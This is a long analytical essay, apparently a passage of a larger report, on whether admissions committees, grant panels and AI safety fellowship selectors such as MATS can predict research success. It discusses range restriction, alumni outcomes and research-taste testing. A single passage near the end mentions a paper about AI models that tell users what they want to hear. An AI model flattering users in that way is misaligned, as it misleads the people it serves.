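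Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships for very talented students, encouragement from leading universities to apply, and better research training in poorer countries. Fellowships would cost relatively little, because Olympiad results already identify many candidates. Finding talented children who have not taken part in competitions would be much harder and could be expensive. Agarwal and Gaule show where talent is being lost, but they did not estimate the cost of recovering it, so a recruiter cannot tell from their results how much a given budget would recover.

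## How well application scores and review panels predict research success

People who choose doctoral students, fellows and grant holders know far more about their applicants than a test at age 13 can reveal. They read transcripts, proposals and letters from supervisors, and often conduct interviews. Many studies nevertheless find no relationship between scores at entry and later success, which seems to support premise 3. But most of these studies followed only the people who were selected, so they substantially understate how well scores can predict success.

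### Predictive validity and range restriction

The predictive validity of a score is its correlation r with later performance, where r is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a programme, that their scores and their later success both follow bell curves, and that the two correlate at 0.5. If the programme admits the 100 people with the highest scores, about 32 of them will be among the 100 applicants who would do best, compared with about 10 if it had chosen at random.

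A researcher who follows only the 100 admitted people will find a correlation of 0.23 instead of 0.5. The admitted people all have high scores, so they differ little in score, while everything else that affects success varies as much as before. This weakening is called range restriction. If u is the standard deviation of scores among the admitted divided by that among all applicants, the correlation among the admitted is

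r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In the example, u is 0.41. The table shows the result for other selection rates.

| Share of applicants admitted | Correlation among those admitted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.18 |

Small samples make the correlation between scores and research success even harder to estimate. With 30 admitted people and a true correlation of 0.23, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −0.14 and 0.55. If selectors also consider things other than the score, Berkson's paradox can lower the estimate further.

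A correlation of 0.5 is also optimistic for predictions several years ahead. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 160 research teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best forecast of school grades explained about 19% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.44. For four of the six outcomes, no team explained more than 6%.

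### Admission to research training

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of admissions. The researchers used data on 4,659 graduates of 80 American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research, and more detailed records of 593 people who had graduated from or left the programmes at two medical schools. They tried to predict outcomes from college grades, scores on the medical school entrance exam, years between college and the programme, and personal details such as age and sex. For the two schools, they also had the admissions committee's overall score, based on the whole application and the interviews.

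None of this predicted who finished quickly, who dropped out, who published more during the PhD, or who later worked in research. In an earlier survey, however, over 70% of programme directors said that research experience in the years after college definitely or probably predicted completion of the programme.

Brass and colleagues used a fairly demanding test. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and treated 70% as the minimum for acceptable prediction. Guessing would get 50%. The score in the worked example would also fail this test, since it would rank only about 60% of such pairs correctly if four in five of the 100 admitted people succeeded.

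Range restriction is probably not the whole explanation, though. MD-PhD programmes take about 700 of 1,800 applicants a year, which is not extremely selective, and the graduates' college grades ranged from 2.09 to 4.00 on a four-point scale. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths by grades or exam scores also didn't show that these measures predicted research success.

The choice of outcomes may matter more. Brass and colleagues counted a career as a success if the graduate worked in academia, government research or industry, and as a failure if they worked in, for example, private practice. There is little reason to expect a science exam to predict which of these a doctor prefers. The number of papers and the standing of the journals are closer measures of research quality, but Brass and colleagues suspect that these depend mostly on the student's mentor and project. They also acknowledge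 that accepted applicants' committee scores may have been too similar to show any relationship with outcomes. None of the outcomes identifies exceptional researchers, so the study can't show whether committees recognise them.

Researchers have argued for longer about the GRE, a general reasoning test that many American graduate schools have required. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, found that GRE scores at Vanderbilt University did not help predict who would complete a PhD, finish sooner or publish more first-author papers. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* replies that such studies took place in highly selective programmes, where nearly everyone reasons well. In one such study, covering four state universities, men who left science doctorates had averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative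 test, compared with 723 for men who finished. This shows that other things decide who finishes among people with high scores, but it is not evidence about people with low scores.

Vanderbilt also ran a programme that largely avoids this objection. Between 2007 and 2011 it admitted 32 students from underrepresented groups based on letters, personal statements and interviews, and ignored their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. In *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) followed the 28 who completed a PhD and concluded that the data rule out even mild relationships between the scores and later performance.

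A sample of 28 students is too small to support that conclusion. Students published 15% more papers for each extra 20 percentile points on the quantitative test, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. The lowest and highest quantitative scorers were 80 points apart. Over that range, the estimate compounds to 75% more papers, and the upper limit to nearly four times as many. The 28 students published a median of 5.5 papers, compared with 5 for 209 students whom Vanderbilt had admitted in the usual way, so a committee that read the rest of the application closely seems to have lost little by ignoring the test.

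Larger studies have mixed results. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* reports that Kuncel and colleagues found that grades and GRE scores helped predict publications among 1,753 students, while Petersen and colleagues found that GRE scores did not predict which of 1,805 students would leave in the first year. Most of these studies also count papers, which is a weak proxy for impact. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, a study from the University of North Carolina, acknowledges that one highly influential paper may represent more work than three small ones.

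A much smaller case more closely resembles the programmes that introduce people to AI safety. Yale Effective Altruism, a student group in a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, ran a selective introductory fellowship. Its organisers interviewed applicants, scored them from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and admitted around 15 each term. They later ranked the fellows by how involved they had become, from those who dropped out to those who went on to lead the group. In four successive cohorts, the correlations between interview score and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers tentatively decided to admit everyone above a baseline if they had room.

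Readers objected that the organisers had measured only the people they admitted. The organisers answered that during some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so the range of people they measured was not very narrow.

If each cohort had 15 fellows, the four correlations average about −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.23. A correlation of 0.5 among everyone interviewed would have shown up as 0.30 to 0.37 among the fellows, which is above that interval, but a correlation of 0.3 would have shown up as roughly 0.2, which is inside it. The interviews were therefore probably not very accurate, but they may have been accurate enough to be useful. Involvement in a student group is also a poor guide to impact.

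### Grant panels

Grant reviewers judge a specific proposal, usually from someone with a research record. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008, a sample the blog Nintil describes as by far the largest in this literature. They compared each proposal's score with the papers, citations and patents that followed, controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution to find out whether reviewers add anything to what a CV already shows.

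Application scores do predict research success. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. Scores predicted the rarest successes even better, as this table shows for the same difference in score.

| Papers among the most cited of their year | Change for a score one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | −16% |
| Top 1% | −19% |
| Top 0.1% | −22% |

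Lars Lefgren, an economist not involved in the study, told Science News that the result suggests reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

However, the score is a weak predictor of a single grant's citations. Before controls, a difference of one standard deviation in score corresponds to about 54 citations for a grant with the average of 291, while the standard deviation of citations was 574.

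Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored in the best 20 percentiles and found that scores within this group predicted productivity poorly. Range restriction must account for some of this, but the scores are still a poor guide for a panel that has to choose within the group. NIH funded only 14% of applications in 2013, so its panels were mostly choosing between proposals whose relative productivity the scores could barely predict.

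In *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026) counted how many papers each researcher in Ireland had each year among the most cited 10% of Irish papers in a subfield. Since most journals belong to several subfields, about a quarter of all papers qualified in at least one. They then looked up 352 people who had won grants from Research Ireland, the national funder, between 2020 and 2025. In each year from 2022 to 2025, only about a third of those who were publishing had any qualifying paper. Winners of European Research Council grants for early- and mid-career scientists did somewhat better, at 33% to 50%.

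Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that panels and citations pick out substantially different people, and they recommend screening applicants by track record before a panel meets. In their data, the panels' choices did no better than researchers with exactly one qualifying paper in 2022. In each of the next three years, between 32% and 37% of the researchers in that group who were still publishing had another qualifying paper.

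But the study has no data on rejected applicants, who may have done worse still. Research Ireland had other aims, such as supporting women and building up newer universities. And researchers chosen for their citations would naturally do better on a measure based on citations.

### Forecasts from publication records

Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, used data on 1.7 million computer scientists to predict their future h-index. Their model explained 92% of the variance five years ahead and 75% ten years ahead, and its most important predictor was the current h-index.

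Forecasts of a scientist's future h-index look accurate largely because an h-index can never fall. Suppose one scientist has an h-index of 10 and another has 40, and each gains between zero and five points at random over five years. The second scientist's will still be higher, and we can predict that without knowing anything about their future work. Xu and colleagues' review describes how Penner and colleagues tested this with the careers of 762 scientists. A standard model explained more than 75% of the variance in future h-index, but it did about as well when Penner and colleagues replaced the real growth with random growth. When they predicted the increase instead of the total, accuracy dropped sharply, and the forecasts were almost worthless for early-career scientists.

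Sajindra and Ó Colgáin avoid this problem because their count starts from zero each year. They grouped researchers by their number of qualifying papers in 2022 and checked how those still publishing in Ireland did in 2025. The numbers include fractions because a paper may qualify in only some of its journal's subfields.

| Qualifying papers in 2022 | Researchers | Median in 2022 | Median in 2025 | Share with any in 2025 |
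|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1,999 | 1.0 | 0 | 32% |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 388 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 52% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 67% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 33 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 61% |
| More than 4 | 29 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 68% |

One highly cited paper predicts little. Several in the same year are a good sign, but beyond two, a higher count hardly improved the forecast. Researchers with more than four qualifying papers in 2022 did about as well in 2025 as those with between two and three, and even the top tenths of the two groups both had close to four. Consistency over time was more informative. Of researchers with qualifying work in only one year from 2022 to 2024, 36% had some in 2025, compared with 66% of those with it in all three.

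Most of the top researchers of 2025 were already successful in 2022. Of the 26 people with more than four qualifying papers in 2025, 23 had been publishing in Ireland in 2022, and 20 of these already had qualifying work then. In sport, by contrast, most adult stars had not been junior stars, but three years is a short time in an established career. The researchers' continued success may also reflect resources as much as talent, because every Irish co-author gets full credit for a paper, so the head of a large group gets credit for many.

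A publication record is therefore useful for recruiting established scientists into a new field. It is much less useful for assessing people who have written one paper or none, and broad recruiting would bring in many such people.

### A case where the rejected carried on

The best way to avoid range restriction is to follow the people selectors judged unpromising, but rejected applicants usually don't get to do the work. Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program is an exception because it gave only advice. According to *Profitable Advice*, the program evaluated 11,000 inventions in twenty years and charged a fee of 262 Canadian dollars in 1995. Its experts rated each invention on 37 points and then formed an overall judgement. Many inventors went ahead despite a bad verdict.

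The ratings were very informative. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% reached the market, while none with the lowest rating did. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, studied 559 of the ideas and confirmed that the experts ranked them accurately. But the experts' estimates of the chances of success were too optimistic overall and too close to 0% or 100%. Åstebro and Koehler think this happened because the experts focused on the details of each invention and neglected how rarely inventions succeed.

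A simple rule did nearly as well as the experts. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Åstebro and Elhedhli counted each invention's good and bad features separately and correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in new cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if nine in ten inventions fail, always predicting failure is right 90% of the time. Åstebro and Koehler also cite a study of 51 venture capitalists, whose accuracy in judging early-stage projects ranged from 17% to 40%. A model that weighted each piece of information equally reached 60%.

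The programme probably makes selection look easier than it is in research. Some inventors must have given up because of a bad rating, which would make the rating look more accurate. An invention can also have an obvious fatal flaw, such as costing more to make than anyone would pay, but a young researcher's weaknesses are rarely so clear. Reaching the market is also a modest success, and the ratings may not predict which inventions would earn a hundred times as much as the rest.

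### Whether panels reject better than they rank

Much of this evidence fits the idea that selectors can recognise weak candidates but can't rank strong ones. The lowest-rated inventions all failed, NIH scores predict little within the best 20 percentiles, and the Irish paper counts stop improving predictions beyond two papers. The pattern seems similar for the medical school entrance exam. Brass and colleagues cite national figures in which 93% of medical students with fairly low grades and exam scores graduated within five years, compared with 97% of those with the highest.

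Other results do not fit this pattern. The very few inventions given the top rating had by far the best chances of success, although the ratings just below it separated inventions much less clearly. NIH scores predicted papers in the top 0.1% better than papers in the top 5%. Among Olympiad contestants, higher scores also made the most difference to the rarest achievements.

The pattern would also appear if selectors were equally accurate at every level. In the worked example, an extra point on the score raises expected success by the same amount for weak and strong applicants alike. Yet the score separates admitted from rejected applicants far better than it separates the admitted from each other:

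| Group | People | Among the 100 who would do best | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half of those admitted | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| Lower-scoring half of those admitted | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| Rejected | 900 | 68 | 7.6% |

Admitted applicants are about four times as likely as rejected ones to be among the best, but those in the top half of the admitted group are only one and a half times as likely as those in the bottom half. A moderately accurate score ranks people poorly when their scores are similar, as they are within a shortlist, so poor ranking there doesn't show that panels have no ability to recognise outstanding people.

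Premise 3 is therefore true if it means that selectors will miss many of the best applicants, but not if it means that they can't do better than chance. Even with a correlation of 0.5, which may be more than most panels achieve, 68 of the best 100 applicants are among the 900 rejected.

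## Records from AI safety training programmes

AI safety training programmes, like admissions committees and grant panels, have to predict who will do good research, and most publish little about how well they do it. In 2026, however, MATS published a large analysis of its applicants and fellows. It is the most direct evidence so far on whether anyone can pick out good AI safety researchers in advance.

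### From open courses to selective fellowships

Entry to the field narrows sharply after the introductory stage. BlueDot Impact's online courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours each. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had trained more than 10,000 in total by 2026. Some of these people studied biosecurity, not AI.

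Research fellowships, which expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, are much harder to enter. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, admits about 3% of its applicants and puts the rate at similar programmes between 1% and 5%. People can apply to several programmes, so their overall chance of entry can be higher than these rates. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programmes has a 14% chance of getting into at least one.

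The MATS fellowship lasts about ten weeks, and fellows who do well can apply for a six-month extension. The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows, and MATS admitted 33% of applicants. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*. By summer 2025 the programme admitted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, about 120 of about 2,200 applicants (roughly 5.5%) received offers.

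MATS became more selective as it grew. It had about a hundred applicants in 2022, judging from that year's figures, and since then the number of places has risen roughly fourfold and the number of applicants more than twentyfold. This is close to what 80,000 Hours recommends to employers, which is to attract a large pool of applicants and select strictly from it.

Premise 4 requires that a larger pool still has a good upper tail. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* provides some indirect evidence. Between the sixth cohort and the ninth, the share of applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS writes in the accompanying text that applicants became less credentialed, which contradicts this table. In the tenth cohort the doctoral share dropped to 8%, but the categories for that cohort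 add up to only 75%, so missing answers may explain much of the drop.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a podcast interview with one of MATS's directors, reports that applicants in practice need some tangible research output, so formal credentials are not the main hurdle. Many of even the rejected applicants have therefore already done some research, and MATS's records provide little evidence about complete beginners.

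### What applications can predict

In an unsigned analysis dated 10 May, MATS (2026) examined applications to its sixth to tenth cohorts, together with mentors' ratings of fellows and records of what alumni published. The tenth cohort, in summer 2026, went through three stages:

1. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, the composite score gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills. About 600 people with the highest scores advanced.
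3. Applicants chose research groups to apply to, and the mentors in each group ranked them. About 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list.

The composite score lowered an applicant's research skills rating by 40% if their experience was far from the topics they applied to work on. This may be sensible for a ten-week project, but it penalises outsiders like those who did well in subfields whose star scientists had died.

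In the whole pool, an applicant ranked by at least one group outscored an unranked applicant 82% of the time. This figure is high partly because only high scorers reached the third stage, where mentors ranked applicants. Among people who reached that stage, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of this group, so MATS recommends a strict minimum score around the 30th to 40th percentile.

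A minimum score would save mentors a lot of reading. But a low score predicted only that mentors would turn an applicant down, and it is unknown what research the rejected applicants would have done as fellows.

The coding test allows a better check because MATS can compare test scores with fellows' later performance. Mentors rated each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, and MATS averaged the four ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the average with coding scores, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the average with several application features at once. The table combines their main results.

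| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding score and mentors' ratings | Variance in ratings explained by all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| Ninth | 78% | 0.02 | 26% |

Coding scores predicted admission but did not predict performance among fellows. The three correlations between coding scores and performance, from 57, 70 and 71 fellows, average about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.06. Including only admitted applicants lowers such correlations, an effect called range restriction, but probably not by enough to make a useful test look useless. If coding scores correlated with performance at 0.3 among all applicants, and the mentors' overall judgement correlated with it at 0.5, the correlation between coding scores and performance among fellows should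 still be about 0.14.

In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower ratings for commitment, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. If mentors accepted less committed applicants only when they coded very well, this pattern would appear among fellows even if good programmers were no less committed in general, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

The figures in the last column of the table are based on 57, 67 and 55 fellows. MATS says that application features explain less than 25% of the variance in ratings, but two of its three figures are higher than that. However, a model fits the data used to build it better than it would fit new data. MATS seems to have used three features for the seventh cohort and seven for each of the later two. If so, the standard correction lowers the three figures to about 2%, 26% and 15%.

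The improvement after the seventh cohort coincided with the addition of reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to the application data. The corrected figures for the two later cohorts correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4 among people who had already passed selection. By comparison, the score in the earlier worked example had a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants but only 0.23 among those admitted. MATS concludes that selecting from applications is "fundamentally hard", but its results are fairly encouraging for this kind of research.

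They may also be inflated. The samples are small, and half of the average rating comes from knowledge and commitment, which a reviewer can judge from an application more easily than research ability. A single overall impression also explains 60% to 70% of the variation across the four ratings. This suggests a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes one aspect of a fellow's work rates the fellow highly on everything.

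The rating scale is the most serious limit for the heavy-tail argument. Ratings run from about 1 to 10 and average between 7.0 and 7.5, so even a fellow with a perfect rating can score only about 1.4 times the average. A researcher with 36 times the average impact, like the best one in the imaginary heavy-tailed field, would get much the same rating as someone who was merely very good. The ratings therefore can't show whether mentors or reviewers recognise the top 1% of researchers.

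MATS suggests that a scoring system can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. As with grant panels, any moderately accurate score would give that impression.

Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows barely changed from the sixth cohort to the ninth. MATS infers that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it scores applicants, which would favour spending on outreach. But mentors may judge each cohort against what they have come to expect, and people who have worked with several cohorts disagree about whether fellows have become better or worse.

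Mentors also look for different skills. Groups working on interpretability gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills, while groups working on control preferred software engineering and soft skills. An applicant rejected by one group may suit another, so the field needs several entry routes as well as enough places.

A small record suggests that first impressions are noisy too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) quotes an anonymous senior researcher who listed 60 junior people from past meetings and compared how promising each had seemed at first with how promising each seemed later. The average hardly changed, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, on a ten-point scale where most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

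The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and two cases are only weak evidence. Even if first impressions correlated at 0.5 with later promise, at least one of the best two people out of 60 would have seemed below average at first about one time in five.

### What alumni went on to do

MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In a 2024 MATS survey, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Together that is 78% of respondents, but it would be only 36% of all alumni of those programmes if no non-respondents worked in the field. The true share is probably well above 36%, though the estimate depends heavily on who responded.

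Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though those words express very different degrees of confidence. 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, so they might well have been keen enough to find another way into the field.

In another survey in 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Research or technical skills came first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. However, the text accompanying these counts ranks connections and CVs above skills. When jobs are scarce, a stronger CV may only help one candidate displace another, whereas new skills add to what the field can do. References are somewhere in between, because they help employers choose better people.

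BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles. Figures from 80,000 Hours on BlueDot's alumni imply about 14%. By either figure, most people who take an introductory course do not quickly move into the field, which is unsurprising when the course takes about a week's work. Because such a course costs much less per person than a fellowship, it can be worth running at a much lower success rate. The MATS fellowship, for example, offers each fellow in its winter 2027 round a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food.

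Publications are a more objective outcome than survey answers. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 69% of alumni from the fifth to eighth cohorts had at least one publication, compared with 14% from the ninth, who had had only about six months to publish. Predictions based on application data ranked someone who published above someone who did not 72% to 78% of the time. However, MATS tested these predictions on the same people it had used to build them, in groups of 21 to 87. A reviewer's score for the applicant's publication record was the best predictor in the two cohorts for which MATS highlights it. Past papers also helped to predict later ones among Irish researchers.

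It is harder to tell whether a few papers dominate, but the totals MATS publishes allow a rough estimate. Its alumni and mentors have produced more than 215 papers with more than 17,000 citations, an average of about 79 each. The collection has an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and the rest have at most 59. The top 27% of papers therefore received at least 46% of the citations.

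The true concentration is probably much higher. A log-normal distribution that matches these totals has a log standard deviation of 1.57, which would give the top 1% of papers about 22% of all citations, the top 10% about 61%, and the median paper 23 citations. The top 1% share is about twice what Sinatra and colleagues found in physics, but MATS's total includes papers from both 2022 and 2026, which makes the counts more unequal for reasons unrelated to quality.

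Even a very unequal distribution of citations wouldn't show that a few fellows account for most of a programme's value. For example, a well-known paper on MATS's publication list, about AI models that tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, only one of whom was a fellow. Many such papers would probably have appeared without the fellow, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

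A programme that admits people who were already likely to succeed will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Finding out what it contributes, and what it loses by being selective, requires following the people it rejected. As of 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Pathfinder, had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two had published the response rate of the survey their results were based on.

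Most of these programmes could make such a comparison with little effort, because they already have application scores, and applicants' employment and publications are largely public. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as Bol and colleagues did for research grants.

With about 60 people in each group, roughly the size of MATS's waiting list in 2026, a study comparing admitted and rejected applicants would probably detect a difference between 75% and 50% working in the field a year or two later. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take several hundred people in each group, so programmes would have to pool their data. Some rejected applicants would join another fellowship, which would make the results harder to interpret.

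A near-miss study would provide no evidence about a programme's strongest fellows, who were never close to the cut-off. This hardly matters for decisions about programme size, because a larger programme would admit people near the cut-off. A harder problem is that exceptional researchers are rare. If 1 in 100 people on each side of the cut-off were exceptional, a group of 60 would contain fewer than one on average, so the study could measure the ordinary benefit of extra places but not the rare large benefit on which the heavy-tail argument depends.

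A randomised trial would give clearer results, but it could disrupt the programme. MATS's mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so many might leave if a lottery assigned them people they did not want. A lottery among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good would avoid most of this problem.

For now, the best evidence on rejected applicants comes from those who reapply. MATS regularly admits people after several attempts, and in its analysis returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. For people who eventually get in, a mistaken rejection is only a delay. But people who reapply are probably more determined than average, and *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions a few who gave up on AI safety after MATS rejected them.

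### Mentors, jobs and the effect of AI

Employers' capacity to hire fellows also limits how many people a programme should train. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They were shortest of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to hire hold back. When they do hire, they look for people who can work almost independently from the start, and turn down promising candidates who would need training. The findings are one interviewer's summary of impressions, but they fit the hiring patterns that 80,000 Hours describes.

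Good mentors are in short supply, although enough people are willing to mentor. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It has still added mentors faster than fellows, from 7 mentors for 31 fellows in 2022 to about 100 for 120 in 2026. Giving the best mentors larger groups would have a drawback, because alumni in the 2024 survey found mentors less valuable when they had very little time for their fellows. The alumni also found mentors with little experience less valuable.

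Supervisors are scarce, and a bad hire takes up time they could spend on someone else. Employers therefore rely heavily on their own or a colleague's experience of working with a candidate, which they trust more than interviews, credentials or publications. This supports a moderate version of premise 3, in which ability is hard to judge from an application but becomes clear once someone does the work.

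Employers disagree about how long it takes to judge a researcher. Some said three months is too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let organisations observe four to five times as many people. Short trials would be a form of broad recruiting, since many people would get a chance and few would stay. They would be worthwhile if a month of work reveals much more than an application does, which nobody seems to have measured.

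MATS distinguishes three types of contributor: "Iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research; "Connectors", who create new lines of research; and "Amplifiers", who manage projects and help others to work well. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which drew on 31 interviews, found that the largest AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Employers still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work.

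Interviewees also expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies already had AI agents building entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, whereas juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Interviewees thought the scarcest skill was research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop unpromising ones without constant guidance. These are forecasts by people in a fast-changing field, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

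In a more recent study of research taste, *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. From the scores they built a test of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher considered one proposal clearly better. Other researchers agreed 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did not do clearly better than guessing. The gap between researchers and models may not last, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and stronger models have appeared since.

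These results are also a reason to be careful about using language models in admissions. MATS already uses them to score applications, and a model that can't tell good research proposals from bad ones may reward applicants who merely write well. Scoring an applicant's record is easier than judging a new idea, but research taste shows mainly in new ideas.

If AI takes over more of the execution, research impact seems likely to become more heavy-tailed. A researcher with good ideas could test many more of them, while another person who can only carry out other people's ideas would add less. Recruiting would then depend more on finding people with unusual judgement, and the average newcomer would contribute less relative to the mentoring they need.

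Experts find this judgement hard to recognise. Before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussing their disagreements in pairs, they agreed with researchers outside the pair 49% of the time overall, and 68% of the time only where a researcher felt strongly confident. The same model wrote all the proposals, and they may have been too similar to separate, which could explain some of the disagreement. But if experienced researchers differ this much over written proposals, a programme that selects for research taste will turn away many people whom other good judges would have admitted.

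## What people in AI safety have concluded from experience

People who recruit, mentor or fund newcomers to AI safety see much that programmes don't publish, such as how someone reasons about an unfamiliar problem. But they remember striking people better than ordinary ones, seldom learn what happened to the people they rejected, and often have a stake in some form of recruiting. Their judgement is therefore weaker evidence than a good follow-up study would be, but no such study exists for AI safety.

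### Ngo's change of mind

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote in an online post from around the end of 2025 that he had changed his mind about recruiting. He had long assumed that outsized success was mostly luck, even though the early members of AI safety had been far more right than academics about AI progress and entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk kept succeeding. He now thinks that such people are much better at what they do.

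Ngo has lost interest in recruiting many people and waiting for some of them to get lucky, a strategy that could work if success were mostly luck. He tries to reach only the very best people, without softening his message. He believes the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who joined earliest. He also thinks that people who need a milder message, or reassurance that respected people already agree, can seldom think clearly about the subject.

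Ngo had earlier set out his objections to Ben Pace's view of how people have impact, which assumes heavy tails, in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace's *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact* responds to an analogy in which gold prospectors walk at random over land where the sizes of gold deposits follow a power law. Their finds follow a power law too, although no prospector is better than another. Pace replies that Einstein and Feynman were clearly not just average physicists who had looked in the right place.

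Examples of researchers chosen after they became famous can't show how common such people are. A run of successes is better evidence of skill than a single success, but if 10,000 people each make three attempts with a 10% chance of success, about ten will succeed all three times by chance. Cumulative advantage makes such runs even more common. The career data suggest that success reflects both luck and lasting differences between people.

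Even if Ngo is right about skill, his policy works only if he can recognise it in advance. Another participant in these debates illustrated this with the example of choosing among 1,000 applicants. An excellent judge of applicants should pick 20 and support them individually. A good judge might do better by inviting 100 to workshops, and a judge who is much better than chance but not really good might do better by putting 400 through an online course.

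A recruiter who followed Ngo's present policy would probably have passed over Ngo himself when he was younger. Ngo says he needed a lot of reassurance before he joined the field, and that he improved because he happened to spend time with exceptional people. He doubts that many others could repeat this.

### Whether the best people come unprompted

One reader agreed with Ngo and added that none of the people he most respects in the field had needed outreach, including those who joined later. But those examples include only people who did join. Another participant in the discussion had worried about an AI takeover since reading a novel in 1994, but assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem and went into cryptography. An invitation might have changed that decision, and nobody knows how many similar people never joined.

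Early entry may also be weaker evidence of independent judgement than Ngo believes. A member of one university college replied that about a dozen people who studied there between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. Friends probably drew each other in, since people who found the subject independently would be unlikely to cluster in one college. Ngo counts people who joined in those years as the field's third wave, so this does not show that friends also recruited the founders.

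Ngo suggests several reasons why the founders might stand out. One is that the founders of any school of thought look brilliant to its members because they handle its ideas best, which would make their lead partly an illusion. He also admits that his picture of the successive waves comes from intuition and gossip.

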